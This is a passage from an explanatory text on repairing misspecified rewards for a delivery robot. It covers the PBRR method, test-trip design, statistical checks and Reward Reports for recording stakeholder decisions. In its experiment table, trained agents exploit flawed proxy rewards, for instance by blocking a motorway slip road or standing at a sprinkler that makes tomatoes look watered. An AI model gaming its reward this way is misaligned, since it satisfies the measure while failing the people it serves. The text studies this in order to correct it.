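Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) trains an agent on the current reward and records some of its runs. It pairs them with runs by a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and collects judgments of which run in each pair is better. It then fits $g$ to all the judgments so far and trains a new agent.

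Many corrections would fit the answers, so PBRR adds two penalties to the usual error $L_{\text{pref}}$ for predicting preferences:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{right}}\left[g(\tau^w)^2 + g(\tau^l)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\left[g(\tau^w)^2\right]$$

Here $\tau^w$ is the preferred run, $\tau^l$ is the rejected one, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the pairs that the proxy reward ranked correctly and incorrectly. The first penalty discourages changes on pairs the proxy already ranked correctly. On pairs it ranked incorrectly, the second penalty favours subtracting points from the rejected run over adding points to the preferred one. This suits rewards that an agent has learned to exploit, because such rewards usually give too many points for something.

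The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks in which the proxy reward produces bad behaviour.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the agent learns | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict rules even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saving money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
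| Motorway traffic | Average speed | Blocking the slip road so that other cars cannot join | 361 |
| Tomatoes | Also pays for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Staying at the sprinkler | 361 |

PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks by the end, and its agents outperformed the reference policies. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the extra penalties. With nine seeds, PBRR had a statistically significant advantage over each alternative in at least one round of every task except traffic. It worked about as well with a random reference policy. However, it failed in the tomato task when the researchers replaced the proxy with a random reward, so it needs a starting reward that is at least partly right.

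The judgements came from the true reward with some random error, not from people. Doubling the noise reduced performance in the tomato task. At that level, the simulated judge was right only 75 per cent of the time on a pair it had previously got right 90 per cent of the time. The experiments also used far more comparisons than the people in one building could provide.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not compare PBRR, which asks people to judge runs, with REVEALE, which asks them to judge explanations. In principle, each has an advantage. With PBRR, a person can object to a run in which the robot blocks a doorway without knowing which metric is missing, and the method can learn to penalise the blocking. REVEALE's explanations can reveal a fault before the agent has acted on it, as when a car's reward ignores dogs that are not with people.

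Repairing the robot's reward with PBRR would also make its decisions harder to explain. The RDX would have a fourth entry, for the correction, with no metric or unit. If the correction contributed −1.2 points to the corridor, nobody could tell whether the robot was avoiding doorways, prams or something irrelevant that the rejected runs had in common. The maker could use the correction to find where the reward is wrong, then replace the correction with a named term.

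### Testing the robot at 19 points

Before retraining the robot with a penalty of 19 points per near contact, its maker should choose test trips. These should include both the disputed trips and trips nobody has complained about, because the new penalty applies to every trip. The next table compares the old robot with a perfectly retrained one that can slow down near people.

| Trip | Request | Penalty 10 | Penalty 19 |
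|---|---|---|---|
| Midday, disputed | Take the ramp | Corridor, 2 min, 0.3 near contacts | Corridor, 3.5 min, 0.2 near contacts |
| Evening, disputed | Keep to the corridor | Corridor, 2 min, 0.26 near contacts | Corridor, 3.5 min, 0.16 near contacts |
| Night, undisputed | No change | Corridor, 2 min, no near contacts | Corridor, 2 min, no near contacts |

A comparison of routes alone would find no difference. The metrics show that the person who asked for the ramp at midday got a third fewer near contacts instead, which may or may not be enough for them. The evening colleague got the requested route, but has a new complaint if they wanted the corridor because it was quick. The maker should also measure what the reward leaves out, such as how often people step aside, since a robot that drives at people would have few near contacts if they moved out of its way.

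The maker also has to recompute the explanations with critics trained on the new policy, because rescaling the old contributions would wrongly favour the ramp. At midday, the new critics give +2.5 points for lateness, +0.6 for energy and −2.85 for near contacts, so the corridor leads by 0.25 points. Energy now decides the route, because without it the ramp would lead by 0.35, and the midday objector might well ask why 6 watt-hours should matter that much.

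With such a small lead, separate training runs could easily end with different routes, so the maker should train several robots with the new penalty and several with the old one. Even if all five of five new robots slow down at midday, the true proportion that would do so could be as low as 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The robot that goes into service must also pass the tests itself, whatever the average. If the maker picks it because it did best on the test trips, the maker should test it again on new trips.

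Scoring the old policy with the new weights helps show whether the weights or the training is at fault. At midday, the old robot's trip is worth −8.7 points with a penalty of 19, so a new robot that scores lower has not learned its task properly. The retrained land-use plan for Xintiandi failed this check. If the robot's behavior stays the same even at a much higher penalty, it may be responding to something like the blue floor, and the maker should test for that before raising the penalty again.

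Finally, the people who objected should see the results. The study by Solomon and colleagues suggests showing them the trip they complained about and the trips that changed most, including any that got worse.

### When no weights satisfy everyone

Testing cannot settle every dispute. For example, if the robot cannot slow down and the ramp averages only 0.005 near contacts in the evening, no penalty satisfies both people. A penalty of 18.2 points, between their two limits, would be the worst choice because the robot would take the corridor at midday and the ramp in the evening, the opposite of what both people asked for.

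The maker can calculate the effects of each option. A penalty of 19 prevents, on average, one near contact in every four midday trips, but makes evening deliveries 4 minutes later. A penalty of 17 keeps both trips quick and leaves the midday risk unchanged. No calculation can show which is right, because that depends on whether the people who bear the risk should have more say than the people who wait for deliveries. The maker could count votes, give pedestrians priority or let the building's owner decide, but each method favours somebody. A separate midday rule would meet both requests, but someone would still have to decide that midday pedestrians deserve protection that evening pedestrians do not get.

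Gilbert and colleagues argue that for many systems, choosing what to optimise amounts to a political decision about risks to different stakeholders. Their template for Reward Reports has places to record such a decision. If the building's manager chose 19 points, the entries might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| Stakeholders | People who use the corridor, staff who wait for deliveries, the building's manager |
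| Reward details, including how the designers scaled the terms | 19 points per near contact, 1 per minute, 0.1 per watt-hour. The manager put safety at midday ahead of speed in the evening |
| Oversight metrics, which are not part of the reward | How often people step aside, how often the robot blocks a doorway |
| Recourse | Anyone in the building can ask the manager to review a decision |
| Update triggers | More than 0.1 near contacts per midday trip, or a request from the people who use the corridor |
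| Changelog | Date of the change, both objections, the options that the manager rejected and why, results of all training runs |

The colleague who lost the argument about the evening can see from these entries who made the decision, why, and what would reopen the question. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a trigger could let a defined group of stakeholders demand an audit. They consider the changelog the main difference between their reports and other machine-learning documentation, because it explains each update in light of earlier reports.

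A Reward Report cannot give users a right of appeal that the operator does not offer. In their example report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022, Gilbert and colleagues write that users' only direct recourse is to vote down individual messages and comment on them.
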